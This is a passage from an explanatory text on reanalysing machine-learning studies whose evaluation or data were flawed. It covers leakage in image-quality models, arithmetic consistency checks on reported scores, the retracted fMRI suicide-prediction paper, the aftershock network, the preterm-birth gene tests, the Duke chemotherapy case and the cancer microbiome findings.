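Several details add to the evidence from the five matching numbers. Without fine-tuning, where the leaks could have no effect, the rebuilt CNN-SVR video model scored 0.66 against a published 0.68. This suggests that the rebuild was faithful and that poor programming doesn't explain the low corrected scores. DeepBIQ's published score was higher on TID2013 than on the photographs, as was the leaky rebuild's, while the correct rebuild scored higher on the photographs. An earlier version of the public code for the video models also contained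 the frame mixing. The MultiGAP-NRIQA paper credited an older method, HOSA, with 0.95 on TID2013, although the original HOSA paper had reported 0.73. Such a large improvement in a baseline's score probably means that the evaluation has become too easy.

The video results also show that the measured effect of repairing a flaw can depend on the order of repairs. For CNN-SVR, mixing frames alone raised the correlation from 0.67 to 0.73, and reusing the fine-tuning videos as test cases alone raised it to 0.69. Together they raised it to 0.85, far more than the two separate increases combined. Mixing frames probably let the network memorize its videos, which helped only when those videos came back as test cases. Fixing the frames first lowers the correlation by 0.16, and then fixing the test set lowers it by 0.02. In the opposite order, fixing the test set lowers it by 0.12 and fixing the frames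 by 0.06. With two flaws, a reanalyst can avoid this problem by reporting all four combinations.

A reanalysis doesn't prove what the original programs did, because different mistakes can produce the same score. This is especially true near the top of the scale, where almost any severe data leak will push a correlation above 0.9. The reanalyst also decides how to reproduce the leak. Götz-Hahn and colleagues fine-tuned the leaky DeepBIQ for 4,900 rounds, close to the 5,000 in the original article, but stopped the correct version when its validation score no longer improved, so the two versions differ in their stopping rule as well as in the leak. The reanalysis is stronger evidence that these methods can't reach the published scores in a fair test than it is for any particular explanation of what went wrong.

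The fifth paper reported a correlation of 0.92 for its model, DeepRN. Saupe was one of its authors, and the investigation began when his group couldn't get comparable results from its own rebuild. The paper's first author then told the group that the fine-tuning had used the entire dataset. But when the group introduced the same leak into the rebuild, the test score reached only 0.89. They remain certain that the published result is wrong but cannot explain how it arose. Even an admitted leak may therefore not account for the published number, either because there was a second error or because the rebuild differs from the original in some unknown way.

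### Checks that need no re-run

Some errors show up in the reported scores alone. Suppose an article describes a test set of 20 positive and 80 negative cases and reports a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity (the share of negatives the model correctly clears) of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.90. A sensitivity of 0.95 means that the model caught 19 of the 20 positives, and a specificity of 0.85 means that it cleared 68 of the 80 negatives. The accuracy has to be

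$$\frac{19 + 68}{20 + 80} = 0.87$$

The reported accuracy of 0.90 is impossible with this test set. It fits a test set with 80 positives and 80 negatives, where the model would get 76 + 68 = 144 of 160 cases right. This suggests that the authors over-sampled the positives before splitting the data, which put copies or synthetic cases in the test set.

The mismatch may be only a labeling error. Some researchers report "balanced accuracy", the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, which is also 0.90 here. If the authors just left out the word "balanced", the model and its evaluation could be fine. The arithmetic shows that the description and the scores are inconsistent, and the reanalyst has to find out why.

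Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, turned this kind of arithmetic into a general test. Once the numbers of positives and negatives are known, the only unknowns are how many of each the model got right. A computer can try every possible pair of these counts and check whether any of them gives all the reported scores after rounding. In one example, with 1,000 positives, 6,000 negatives and three scores given to four decimals, only two of about six million pairs fit, and none fit if the accuracy is changed from 0.6801 to 0.6811. The test involves no probability, so if no pair fits, either the scores or the assumed test set must be wrong.

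Cross-validation makes it harder to check whether reported scores are possible, because papers often average the scores over the folds and may not state how many positives each fold contained. In such cases, Fazekas and Kovács check every possible division. One of the premature-birth papers used a dataset with 38 positives and 262 negatives and reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 from five-fold cross-validation. None of the 918 ways to divide the cases into folds can produce these scores. The paper mentioned over-sampling the positives to 244 but did not make clear whether this was done only for training. The scores become possible with 244 positives in the evaluation, which agrees with what the Ghent team concluded by rebuilding the models.

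The method can cover far more papers than re-running can. Fazekas and Kovács had earlier tested 100 papers on finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Most of these papers ranked methods by their scores on the same 20 test images. Some researchers had counted every pixel, including the black border that makes up about 30% of each picture and is trivial to classify, while others had counted only the pixels inside the circular view. About 30% of the scores fitted neither way of counting. Each of the rest fitted only one, so the papers had been ranking methods on figures that weren't comparable.

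They also checked the ten most cited papers from a survey on classifying skin lesions. Three were unsuitable for testing, two had no inconsistencies, three had a few that could be typing errors, and two had serious ones. One of the last two reported an accuracy higher than both its sensitivity and its specificity, which is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of them. The other used an unusual weighting that made its "sensitivity" the same as accuracy. The inconsistency disappeared once the testers allowed for this, but the scores still couldn't be compared with those of other papers.

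Passing the test is weak evidence that a study is sound, because a model trained on its own test cases can still have consistent scores. Large test sets and scores rounded to two decimals leave many pairs of counts that fit the scores, so the test misses more errors. It doesn't apply to the AUC, which isn't calculated from counts of right and wrong answers.

### The reanalyst's own choices

Articles leave out details that the reanalyst has to fill in. The DeepBIQ article gave no learning rate or batch size (the number of images the network processes at a time), and DeepBIQ's developers told Götz-Hahn and colleagues that no public implementation existed. The reanalysts chose a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 83 images. Such choices can affect the conclusions. In the DeepRN rebuild, the reanalysts used the article's learning rate of 0.01. A rate of 0.0001 worked better when the evaluation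 was correct and worse when it contained the leak, so the rate partly determined how damaging the leak appeared to be.

A reanalyst who expects to find an error can select low scores, just as an author who wants a good result can select high ones. In the earlier example of 20 equally good models with a true accuracy of 0.70, the worst would score about 0.61 by luck alone. If a paper leaves three steps unspecified and each has three reasonable options, there are 27 possible reconstructions. Reporting only the lowest-scoring one would make a sound study look bad.

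Reanalysts should settle the choices the article leaves open before seeing the corrected score, or run all the reasonable versions and publish the whole range of results. If the claim fails in 26 of 27 versions, the unstated steps hardly matter, but if it fails in 12, it is fair to conclude that the article doesn't contain enough information to decide. The write-up should list every gap with the option chosen and the reason, and give the published score, the recovered score and the score after each repair side by side, including repairs that made no difference. It should disclose any stake the reanalysts have in the result, as Götz-Hahn and colleagues disclosed Saupe's part in DeepRN. They also released their code, trained networks and unaveraged results. Kapoor and Narayanan had a colleague review their code before publication, and he found things to correct.

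## Studies whose evaluation was at fault

The three studies below used real measurements of people or earthquakes. The errors came in choosing predictors, scoring the model or deciding what to compare it with. After correction, two of the scores fell to about the level of guessing. The earthquake score held up, but a formula with three adjustable numbers matched it.

### Suicidal thoughts and brain scans

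In 2017 Marcel Just, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that they could tell from brain activity which young adults were having suicidal thoughts. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow through small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. In the scanner, participants saw 30 words one at a time and thought about what each meant. Ten words concerned suicide ("death", "overdose"), ten were negative ("cruelty", "gloom") and ten were positive ("carefree", "praise"). Participants went through the list six times.

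The team recruited 79 people but based its main analysis on 34, 17 with suicidal thoughts and 17 without. It kept only people whose scans were clear enough for a program to work out which word they were thinking about. The model was a naive Bayes classifier, which learns the typical range of each predictor in each group and assigns a new person to the group that fits better. In leave-one-out cross-validation, it correctly classified 15 of the 17 people with suicidal thoughts and 16 of the 17 others, or 91% overall. Random guessing would do at least this well about once in 2.6 million attempts.

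The coin-toss figure applies only if the researchers fixed the predictors in advance, and they didn't. The final model used 6 of the 30 words and 5 of about 25 brain regions. The team started with the word that best separated the groups, "death", then added whichever word helped most, and continued until another word lowered the accuracy. It chose the regions in a similar way. A search like this that ends with six words has to score 189 sets of words (30 + 29 + 28 + 27 + 26 + 25, plus 24 in the round that stops it). Finding five regions among 25 takes another 135.

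If the search judged all 324 candidates on the same 34 people, it used all the data to select predictors, an error that leave-one-out cross-validation doesn't prevent. If 324 models guessed independently at random on 34 people, the best of them would get about 75% right. A stepwise search can score even higher by chance, because each round adds to the lucky gains of earlier rounds.

Verstynen and Kording (2023), in *Overfitting to 'predict' suicidal ideation*, re-ran the classifier with the code and data that Just's team had released. The release did not include the exact code for selecting words and regions, so they could not repeat the original search. They could still switch the selection off by giving the model all the words, all the regions or both. They also ran their own stepwise search.

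| Words | Regions | Accuracy | Correct, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published 6 | The published 5 | 91% | 31 |
| All 30 | The published 5 | 59% | 20 |
| The published 6 | All | 65% | 22 |
| All 30 | All | 41% | 14 |
| 1, from the new search | 2, from the new search | 32% | 11 |

Verstynen and Kording consider the run with all words and all regions the only unbiased one. The original team had chosen the regions by checking whether voxels responded consistently each time a word came up, without using the held-out person's data.

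The drop from 91% does not by itself prove a leak. If "death" really does separate the groups better than "superior", adding 24 uninformative words would also lower a score computed without a leak. A more direct test would repeat the search in every round, using only the other 33 people. Verstynen and Kording did not report this test, but argued that with so few people, nobody could find one consistent set of words and regions without using everyone's data. Their own search is also an imperfect stand-in for the original. It picked the word "vitality" and two regions, only one of which was in the published set. It too used everyone's data, yet it led to the lowest score in the table, probably because it selected predictors with one method (logistic regression) and scored them with another. Their evidence showed that the 91% depended entirely on one set of words and regions, and it made a leak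 the likely reason, which the original authors later confirmed.

#### Why the corrected score is below 50%

Verstynen and Kording describe 41% as "well below chance", which sounds as if the model had learned something backwards. With 34 people it is an ordinary result. The 95% interval for 14 correct out of 34, by Wilson's formula with $\hat p = 14/34$, $n = 34$ and $z = 1.96$, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \approx 0.42 \pm 0.16$$

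or 26% to 58%, which includes 50%. A coin would get 14 or fewer right about one time in five.

Leave-one-out also tends to give a useless model an accuracy below 50% when the groups are the same size. Holding out one of the 17 people with suicidal thoughts leaves 16 of them and 17 others to train on. A model that learns nothing from the predictors and just predicts the more common group will then predict "no suicidal thoughts", which is wrong. Holding out someone from the other group reverses the majority, so the model is wrong again and would score 0 out of 34 overall.

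Leaving a person out shifts their group's average away from their own value. Suppose two groups both average 10 on some brain measurement, and the person held out from a group of 17 has a value of 26. The remaining 16 members average (170 − 26)/16 = 9. The person is now 17 units from their own group's average and 16 from the other group's, so a model that picks the nearer average gets it wrong. This happens to every held-out person when the two full groups have the same average. In a study where the groups barely differ, a leave-one-out score of 41% or even 32% is therefore a sign of no signal, and this effect is enough to explain why the score is below 50%.

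#### An earlier critique and its reply

Dukart, Weis and colleagues had published other reasons for doubt two years before Verstynen and Kording's paper appeared. In *Towards increasing the clinical applicability of machine learning biomarkers in psychiatry* (2021), they took six settings that the original team had fixed by hand, such as the maximum region size and the number of voxels to start from, and re-ran the analysis, changing one setting at a time. Every published setting gave the highest accuracy of the values tried, and even small changes often lowered it a lot. If each setting had only two options and the researchers had picked without regard to accuracy, all six choices would be the better one about once in 64 times.

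Dukart and colleagues also objected to the study's main evidence that the model worked on other people. Just's team had tested the trained model on 21 people with suicidal thoughts whose scans had been too noisy for the main analysis, and reported 87% accuracy. But the comparison group was the same 17 people without suicidal thoughts whose scans had been used to train the model. The team did not test the 24 other people without suicidal thoughts who had been excluded from the main analysis. So the only new evidence was that the model assigned 17 of the 21 people with noisy scans to the suicidal group. A model that assigned most noisy scans to that group would have done just as well, and testing the 24 others would have revealed this.

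Just, Cherkassky and Brent (2021) answered in the same issue with *Reply to*. Retraction Watch, a news site that follows withdrawn papers, summarizes the reply in *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans*. The authors rejected much of the criticism, conceded that the sample was small and looked forward to results from a larger study already under way.

#### From publication to retraction

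Reviewers warned the journal about the study before it was published, according to peer-review records described in Retraction Watch's *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place*. One reviewer asked for a test on a separate group of people, and a reviewer of the revised manuscript suspected that "some liberties are being taken" to improve the results. The chief editor rejected the paper in July 2017 and invited a revision with an independent replication. The journal published the paper that October without the replication. The records contain no explanation, and the journal declined to discuss it.

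Verstynen found the paper in 2020 while looking for examples for a data science course. That April, he and Kording told the authors that they couldn't replicate the result and suspected a leak. The authors thanked them but did not follow up. The journal received their critique on 1 September 2020 and published it on 6 April 2023, 31 months later. The authors had submitted a reply, and both texts had been through peer review. While revising the reply, the authors found that Verstynen and Kording were right, so the journal published a retraction notice instead. According to the notice, the accuracy was too high because the predictors "were tuned to that particular dataset". All the authors agreed to retract. By then other papers had cited the study 134 times.

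Simon Eickhoff, who led the 2021 critique, told Retraction Watch that he saw "no fundamental difference" between his objections and the later ones and found the timing of the retraction puzzling. He would have preferred to keep the article online with both critiques. Verstynen hadn't set out to get the paper retracted either. He pressed the matter because of the paper's subject, the publicity it received and the clinical study that followed from it.

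The National Institute of Mental Health had given Just and his co-author David Brent $3.8 million over five years for that follow-up study, and their application had included the 2017 findings. Carnegie Mellon University announced that the money would pay for a much larger sample, with comparison patients who had other psychiatric illnesses. After the retraction, Just said in a statement that the error had made the finding look stronger than it was, but that "the main effect is present and clearly reliable".

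The promised study has now appeared. In *Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self*, Just, Mason and colleagues (2026) again argue that suicidal thoughts change how people represent death, but the accuracy is far lower. Dolan (2026), in *How “mindreading” AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts*, reports that the model separated the final sample's 89 people with suicidal thoughts from its 65 healthy people with about 57% to 61% accuracy, using only the words related to suicide. The researchers left out another 77 people whose minds had wandered during the task.

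An accuracy of 57% to 61% is hard to distinguish from no predictive ability, since 89 of the 154 participants had suicidal thoughts and a rule that put everyone in that group would be right 58% of the time. The reported figure therefore means little unless the researchers corrected for the unequal groups. In the new study, the positive and negative words did no better than chance, yet five of the six words selected in 2017 ("cruelty", "trouble", "carefree", "good" and "praise") came from those two categories. Only "death" belonged to the category that still shows an effect, and the new study found that "death" and "funeral" were enough on their own. There may well be a real signal, but it is much too weak for the clinical test that the 2017 result seemed to promise, and Dolan also says it is too weak to use as a diagnostic tool.

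### Where aftershocks strike

A large earthquake changes the stress in the surrounding rock, and seismologists have long tried to use these changes to predict where aftershocks will occur. Their standard tool, the Coulomb failure criterion, predicts more aftershocks where the change pushes faults closer to slipping and fewer where it holds them back. In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and three colleagues reported in *Nature* that a deep neural network did far better, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.58 for the Coulomb criterion.

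"Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes" used 199 earthquakes from around the world and divided the area around each into cells, about 131,000 in all. A cell counted as positive if it had at least one aftershock. For each cell, the study calculated six numbers describing how the main earthquake had changed the stress there. The neural network's 12 inputs were the absolute values of these numbers and the negatives of those absolute values. It had six hidden layers of 50 units each, giving (12 × 50 + 50) + 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) + (50 + 1) = 13,451 adjustable weights.

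Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, report matching this result with much smaller models. With the same 12 inputs, a network with one hidden layer of 30 units (421 weights) reached an AUC of 0.85, as did a network with two hidden layers of eight units (185 weights). A single neuron, which is equivalent to logistic regression, still reached about 0.85 with only one input, the sum of the absolute stress changes.

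Finally, they dropped stress altogether. Their last model uses only the distance $r$ from the cell to the part of the fault that broke and the average distance $d$ that the fault slipped:

$$\Pr(\text{aftershock}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 - \beta_1 \log r + \beta_2 \log d)}}$$

The model gives the odds of an aftershock as $e^{\beta_0}\, d^{\beta_2} / r^{\beta_1}$. The odds rise with the slip and fall as a power of the distance, so if $\beta_1$ were 2, a cell twice as far away would have a quarter of the odds. The model has three parameters, and it predicted aftershocks at least as well as the deep network. It also matches what seismologists already knew, that aftershocks become less common with distance from the rupture according to a power law.

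The network added so little because of its inputs. Stress rises on some sides of a fault and falls on others, and taking absolute values removes that difference. The remaining values reflect roughly how strong the disturbance was, which depends mainly on how far away the fault is and how much it slipped. Mignan and Broccardo's maps show that the network's predictions spread on all sides of the fault, much like those of the simple formula. The network beat the Coulomb criterion, but that criterion's score of 0.58 was a weak baseline when distance was available.

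DeVries and her colleagues had come close to this finding themselves when they tested several simple measures of stress to interpret the network. Three of the measures had about the same AUC as the network. Mignan and Broccardo regard these three as the baselines the network should have had to beat. *Nature* published their objection as a comment in 2019, with a reply from Brendan Meade, who co-wrote the 2018 paper.

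#### A complaint about leakage

Rajiv Shah, a data scientist at the machine-learning company DataRobot, had gone to the journal with a different complaint. *Stand Up for Best Practices* (Shah, 2019) alleges that information had leaked between the training and test data, and that a six-layer network was unnecessary when simpler models did as well. Shah's most striking evidence is that the AUC was much higher on the test data than on the training data. A model normally does best on its training data, so the result suggests a problem with the split, but not necessarily leakage, since a test set that happened to contain easier earthquakes would have the same effect.

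Shah wrote to DeVries, got no answer about the problem, and then spent six months preparing an analysis for *Nature*. The journal replied in January 2019 that it saw no need for a correction. It wrote that the authors were "concerned primarily with using machine learning as [a] tool to extract insight", and not with the details of the algorithm. Shah says the authors' response was much harsher. Shah published the exchange and the code, and argued that anyone who relies on a predictive model is responsible for how well it was built.

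If data leaked, the 0.85 is too high and nobody knows how well the method works on new earthquakes. The 0.85 can be correct even if a simple model does equally well, but then it is no evidence for deep learning or for a new insight into stress.

The simple model reached the same AUC on these data, though a formula with three adjustable numbers can't memorize 131,000 cells as a flexible model might. Memorization of leaked data is therefore unlikely to account for most of the 0.85. An unusually easy test set would still raise both models' scores, so Shah's observation remains unexplained.

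*Nature*'s defence is stronger against Shah's criticism than against Mignan and Broccardo's. If the network's purpose was insight, a moderate error in its AUC might not matter much. But the insight was that certain measures of stress govern where aftershocks occur, and Mignan and Broccardo's result suggests that those measures mostly stand in for distance from the fault. Their criticism could hold even if the algorithm's details were correct.

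### Premature birth and gene activity in blood

In most cases doctors can't predict which women will go into labour too early. A 2016 study by Heng and colleagues proposed a blood test for this. It measured the activity of thousands of genes in the blood of women from a pregnancy study in Calgary, Canada, at about 20 weeks and again at about 30. A model based on eight genes identified 65% of the women who later had a spontaneous premature birth, and correctly ruled it out for 88% of the others.

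Hornaday, Werbicki and colleagues (2025) tried to confirm this in two ways in *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth*, which they call "a cautionary tale". The Calgary study had stored four tubes of blood from each woman at each visit, and one was still unused. The team used it to measure the genes again for 47 women who had given birth early and 45 who had not. The new assay could measure seven of the eight genes, but two of the seven were too faint to detect in more than half of the women. Four of the other five differed between the groups, but only in the earlier samples. Because the blood had been in storage for years and the team could not check how well each gene had lasted, the missing genes are weak evidence against the original study.

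For its other check, the team reanalyzed the original data on 165 women, 51 of whom had given birth early. The team tried five methods, from logistic regression to a neural network, hoping that newer methods would improve on the original model. At first they seemed to, with the neural network reaching an AUC of 0.85 on the test cases.

A reviewer of an earlier version, which the journal rejected, found that the evaluation was flawed because the team had used all the women to choose the genes. Before splitting the data, it had compared the two groups gene by gene and kept only the genes whose activity differed. Researchers in this field often begin with such a comparison as an exploratory study and don't think of it as part of the training. Hornaday and colleagues repeated the comparison inside each round of cross-validation, using only the women in the training set, and also tested the models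 on 98 women from a separate study in Detroit.

| Model | AUC in training, with the leak | AUC in testing, with the leak | AUC in training, repaired | AUC in testing, repaired | AUC in Detroit, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Neural network | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The leak raised the neural network's score by 0.30 and logistic regression's by 0.11. The team would have concluded from the leaky results that a neural network is much better than logistic regression at predicting premature birth, but neither is useful in practice once the leak is fixed. The repaired logistic regression flagged 28% of the women who gave birth early and 20% of those who didn't. The leaky neural network also scored higher on the test data than on the training data, which is Shah's warning sign, and in this case the leak is certain.

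With the evaluation corrected, the best of the five methods scored 0.59. A random forest scored 0.99 in training but only 0.54 in testing, so it had overfit the training data. Gene selection was also unstable, as no predictor was selected more than twice in ten rounds on slightly different groups of women.

Hornaday and colleagues then shuffled the outcomes before any of the other steps and reran the logistic regression and the neural network. The test AUCs were 0.50 and 0.49, so the repaired procedure no longer finds signal where there is none. But the neural network still scored 0.80 in training on the shuffled outcomes, so a training score of 0.87 on the real outcomes is very little evidence that the genes predict them.

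Differences between the two cities can't be the main reason the repaired models failed in Detroit, because they had already failed on women from Calgary. The Detroit result would be ambiguous by itself, since a model could fail there because premature birth has different causes in the two groups. The Detroit women were younger, 92% of them were African American, and half of those who gave birth early had done so before, compared with 17% in Calgary.

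What went wrong in 2016 is less certain. Hornaday and colleagues write only that the original model "may have been unintentionally impacted" by the same leak. They have not rebuilt a model that reproduces the published 65% and 88%, whereas Götz-Hahn and colleagues obtained such a match for image quality. Their evidence is that the leak can produce impressive results from these data and that they found almost no predictive ability when they evaluated without it. They believe the leakage was entirely unintentional, which is easy to accept because they made the same mistake while checking someone else's model and would have published it if the reviewer had missed it.

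### How much a single case can prove

The premature-birth study gives the clearest evidence of the three, because the same team ran the analysis with and without the leak. Selecting genes on all the data was enough to raise the AUC from about 0.55 to 0.85. For the brain scans, the reanalysis and the authors' admission together show that tuned predictors inflated the 91%, but nobody has published how much the figure changes when the search is repeated properly in each round. For the aftershocks, three adjustable numbers were enough to get the published score, so the score isn't evidence that the problem needs a deep network.

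These three cases don't show how often such errors occur. People re-ran these papers because something about them stood out and the data were available. Verstynen remembered a result that seemed either brilliant or wrong, and Shah distrusted a claim of unprecedented accuracy in a famous journal. Someone who searches for suspicious results with open data will find a few whether one paper in a hundred is flawed or one in two. Verstynen suspects that "probably a lot of studies" from the same period have similar problems, and he may be right, but estimating the share requires choosing papers by a rule that doesn't depend on how suspicious they look.

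## Studies whose data were at fault

The brain scans, earthquake records and blood samples in the last section were sound, so a corrected evaluation could show how much signal they contained. In the studies below, outcomes were attached to the wrong patients, or the predictors did not measure what the researchers thought they did. Properly separating the training and test data would not have helped, because both had the same errors.

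### Chemotherapy tests at Duke University

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and their colleagues at Duke University published a method in *Nature Medicine* for predicting which chemotherapy drug would work for a patient. It relied on the NCI-60, a standard panel of human tumor cell lines that laboratories grow and expose to cancer drugs. For each drug, they picked the most sensitive and the most resistant cell lines, found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and trained a model on those genes to predict from the gene activity of a patient's tumor whether the drug would work. *Discover* magazine ranked the method among the top six genetics stories of the year.

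Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the Duke team's method and asked two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to look into it. They exchanged questions with the Duke team from November 2006 to June 2007 but still couldn't reproduce the published results. They then used the posted files and printed figures to work out what the Duke team must have done. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, call this "forensic bioinformatics".

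#### Swapped outcomes

The Duke team tested its model for the drug doxorubicin on 122 leukemia patients and reported that 23 were sensitive to the drug and 99 resistant. The public dataset it cited as the source had 94 sensitive patients and 28 resistant ones. Because the proportions were almost reversed, the statisticians suggested in 2007 that somebody had swapped the labels. Potti and Nevins replied that the labels were accurate and posted a data file.

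The Duke team's doxorubicin file had 144 columns, one for each sample, and 8,958 rows, one for each gene, all unnamed. Baggerly and Coombes worked out how the team had rescaled the numbers, rescaled the public NCI-60 data in the same way, and looked for matches. All 8,958 rows matched, which identified the 22 cell lines in the training set. One line in the "sensitive" group was NCI/ADR-RES. "ADR-RES" stands for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin, so the "sensitive" and "resistant" training labels were reversed.

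The test samples also had errors. Only 84 of the 122 were distinct, and one appeared four times, labelled once as sensitive and three times as resistant. The journal published a correction in 2008, and the Duke team replaced the file with a list of 95 samples. Fifteen of those were duplicates, and six samples still had both labels. Baggerly and Coombes compared the 80 distinct samples with the original leukemia study and found that the Duke list labelled as resistant 29 to 35 patients whom the original researchers would have called sensitive. A different cutoff between the two groups couldn't explain this, because the measured responses of the relabelled groups overlapped.

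Reversing every label turns an AUC of 0.9 into 0.1. A doctor who relies on a model trained on the reversed labels will give the drug to the patients least likely to benefit.

#### Shifted gene names

The Duke team later published a model for cisplatin, another common drug, with a list of 45 genes. When Baggerly and Coombes plotted the activity of these genes in the 30 cell lines used for this drug, the sensitive and resistant lines looked alike. They had seen off-by-one errors in earlier Duke lists, so they tried replacing each gene with the one in the next row of the data table. The cell lines then fell into two clear groups, because the published gene names had been shifted by one row relative to the measurements.

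They still didn't know which cell lines the Duke team had used. They guessed 10 resistant and 7 sensitive lines from the plot, ran the Duke software on them, and counted how many of the shifted genes it selected. The first guess gave 30. They then tried every change to the status of a single cell line and kept the best one, which raised the count to 36 and then to 41. With the final 9 resistant and 6 sensitive lines, the software reproduced the published figure exactly. The match can't be luck: two random lists of 45 from an array of about 22,000 genes would share, on average,

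$$\frac{45 \times 45}{22{,}000} \approx 0.09$$

genes.

The Duke paper had singled out the four entries that the software did not select. They involved ERCC1, ERCC4 and another DNA-repair gene, and the paper argued that such genes made the model biologically plausible, since cells resist cisplatin by repairing their DNA. Two of the four could not have been in any model built from these data, because the arrays don't measure them.

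Duke's investigators maintained that nearly all the errors were clerical and did not affect the tests. This is a reasonable defence for the shifted names, since a model can use the right measurements even if the list printed afterwards is wrong. It doesn't cover the reversed labels, and Baggerly and Coombes found at least one reversal for every drug they could check in more than one source.

#### A correct AUC from predictions nobody could rebuild

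In 2007 Bonnefoi and colleagues, a group that included Potti and Nevins, reported that the method also worked for combinations of drugs in a European breast cancer trial. The best result was for cyclophosphamide, with an AUC of 0.943. Baggerly and Coombes obtained the individual predictions from the trial's statisticians in Lausanne and reproduced the AUC of 0.943. When they made their own predictions from the gene measurements, they got 0.348. Their predictions were approximate because the trial had used a different type of array and they had to match genes across the two. That could weaken a real signal, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.943 to below 0.5.

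It was also doubtful that the model could have learned anything about cyclophosphamide from the cell lines, because the drug only becomes active after the body has processed it and so has no direct effect on cells in a dish. The cell lines listed for it were among those the Duke team had used for a different drug, pemetrexed.

The rules for combining drugs were odd too. The probability that at least one of two independent drugs works is $p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2$. For four drugs, the Duke team had used

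$$p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4 - p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4$$

If each of the four drugs has a probability of 0.5, the team's rule gives 1.94, but the correct answer is $1 - 0.5^4 \approx 0.94$. Because all the results were above 1, the team rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The breast cancer trial used two other rules, so it was unclear what the trial had validated. When Baggerly and Coombes repeated the whole method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

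#### Trials, reviews and retractions

By then Duke was using the tests to choose treatments for patients in three clinical trials, two for lung cancer and one for breast cancer. The first trial had opened in 2007. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, examined the case in *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) and reported that the trials had enrolled 127 patients by July 2010.

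Journals had been slow to take up the criticism. *Nature Medicine* printed a letter from the statisticians in 2007 alongside Duke's reply, and later printed two corrections. The *Journal of Clinical Oncology* declined the statisticians' letter about the cisplatin paper, and *Lancet Oncology* rejected the one about the European trial. The statisticians set out their full case in a statistics journal in 2009. Around the same time, reviewers at the National Cancer Institute found discrepancies in a proposal for a new trial that would have used six of the Duke tests. The institute contacted Duke, which suspended its three trials that October.

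Duke then asked two outside statisticians whether the methods were valid. In November, during their review, Baggerly sent Duke a report showing that all the validation samples in newly posted data were mislabelled. University leaders did not pass it on for fear it would "bias" the review. The reviewers also believed, wrongly, that none of the trials used the pemetrexed test. They concluded that the approach was "viable and likely to succeed", although they could find no description of the methods detailed enough for others to repeat them. The trials restarted in early 2010.

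The National Cancer Institute discovered that it was partly funding one of the trials and asked for the data behind the cisplatin test. Its staff couldn't reproduce the results, and in June 2010 they asked Duke for the original records. William Barry, who worked on the Duke data, found that the drug-sensitivity figures sent to the institute differed from the source data. The test's predictions matched the altered figures well but had no relation to the true ones. Duke ended the trials. Journals retracted the cisplatin paper in November 2010, the *Nature Medicine* paper in January 2011 and the European trial paper that February.

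Duke also found changes in its copy of a dataset of 133 breast cancer patients from MD Anderson, 34 of whom had responded to treatment. The copy listed 12 responders as non-responders and 12 non-responders as responders. The totals stayed at 34 and 99, so counting the labels, as the statisticians had done with the leukemia data, would not have revealed the changes.

A change of that size can make a useless test look good. A test that flags 34 of the 133 patients at random would be expected to catch about 9 of the 34 true responders, a sensitivity of 26%. If 12 of the flagged non-responders are then relabeled as responders, and 12 of the missed responders as non-responders, the test appears to catch 21 of 34, or 62%, and its specificity appears to rise from 75% to 87%.

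The Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) concludes that Potti altered this dataset and others to make the predictors look more accurate, in one case switching the outcome for 46 of 89 samples. The notice lists nine retracted papers. Potti settled with the department and neither admitted nor denied the findings. Baggerly and Coombes had described what they found as simple errors that are easy to make in a spreadsheet. They could show from the public files that the labels were wrong, but showing how some of them became wrong required Duke's internal records.

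### Cancer types from microbial DNA

Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and their colleagues at the University of California San Diego searched The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive of tumor sequences, for traces of microbes. Their *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), published in *Nature*, covered 18,116 samples and 33 types of cancer. They reported that each major cancer had its own mix of microbes and that models trained on the microbial counts could tell cancers apart with near-perfect accuracy. The company Micronoma grew out of the work.

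Abram Gihawi, Steven Salzberg and colleagues downloaded the original data and published *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* in October 2023. Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Retraction Watch that most of the reported bacteria were absent or hundreds of times rarer than Poore's team had reported. Some of the organisms made no biological sense, such as Hepandensovirus, which infects shrimp but was the most important predictor of one adrenal cancer.

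#### Human DNA counted as bacteria

Sequencing machines read DNA in millions of short fragments, or reads, and nearly all the reads from a tumor are human. Researchers looking for microbes discard the reads that match the human genome and compare the rest with a database of microbial genomes. Some published bacterial genomes contain stretches of human DNA that contaminated the sample during handling. A leftover human read that matches one of these stretches is counted as bacterial.

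Even a small error rate can produce far more false bacterial reads than real ones. Suppose a sample has 100 million human reads and 100 bacterial ones. If the filter removes 99% of the human reads, a million remain. If 1% of those match a contaminated stretch of a bacterial genome, the researcher counts 10,000 false bacterial reads and 100 real ones. Gihawi and colleagues found millions of false matches across the samples and concluded that most of the sequences identified as bacterial were human.

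#### A transformation that encoded the cancer type

Poore's team also transformed the counts before training its models, to remove differences between the centres that had sequenced the tumors. The first step was a standard program called voom, which converts a count $c$ in a sample with $N$ counted reads into

$$y = \log_2\left(\frac{c + 0.5}{N + 1} \times 10^6\right)$$

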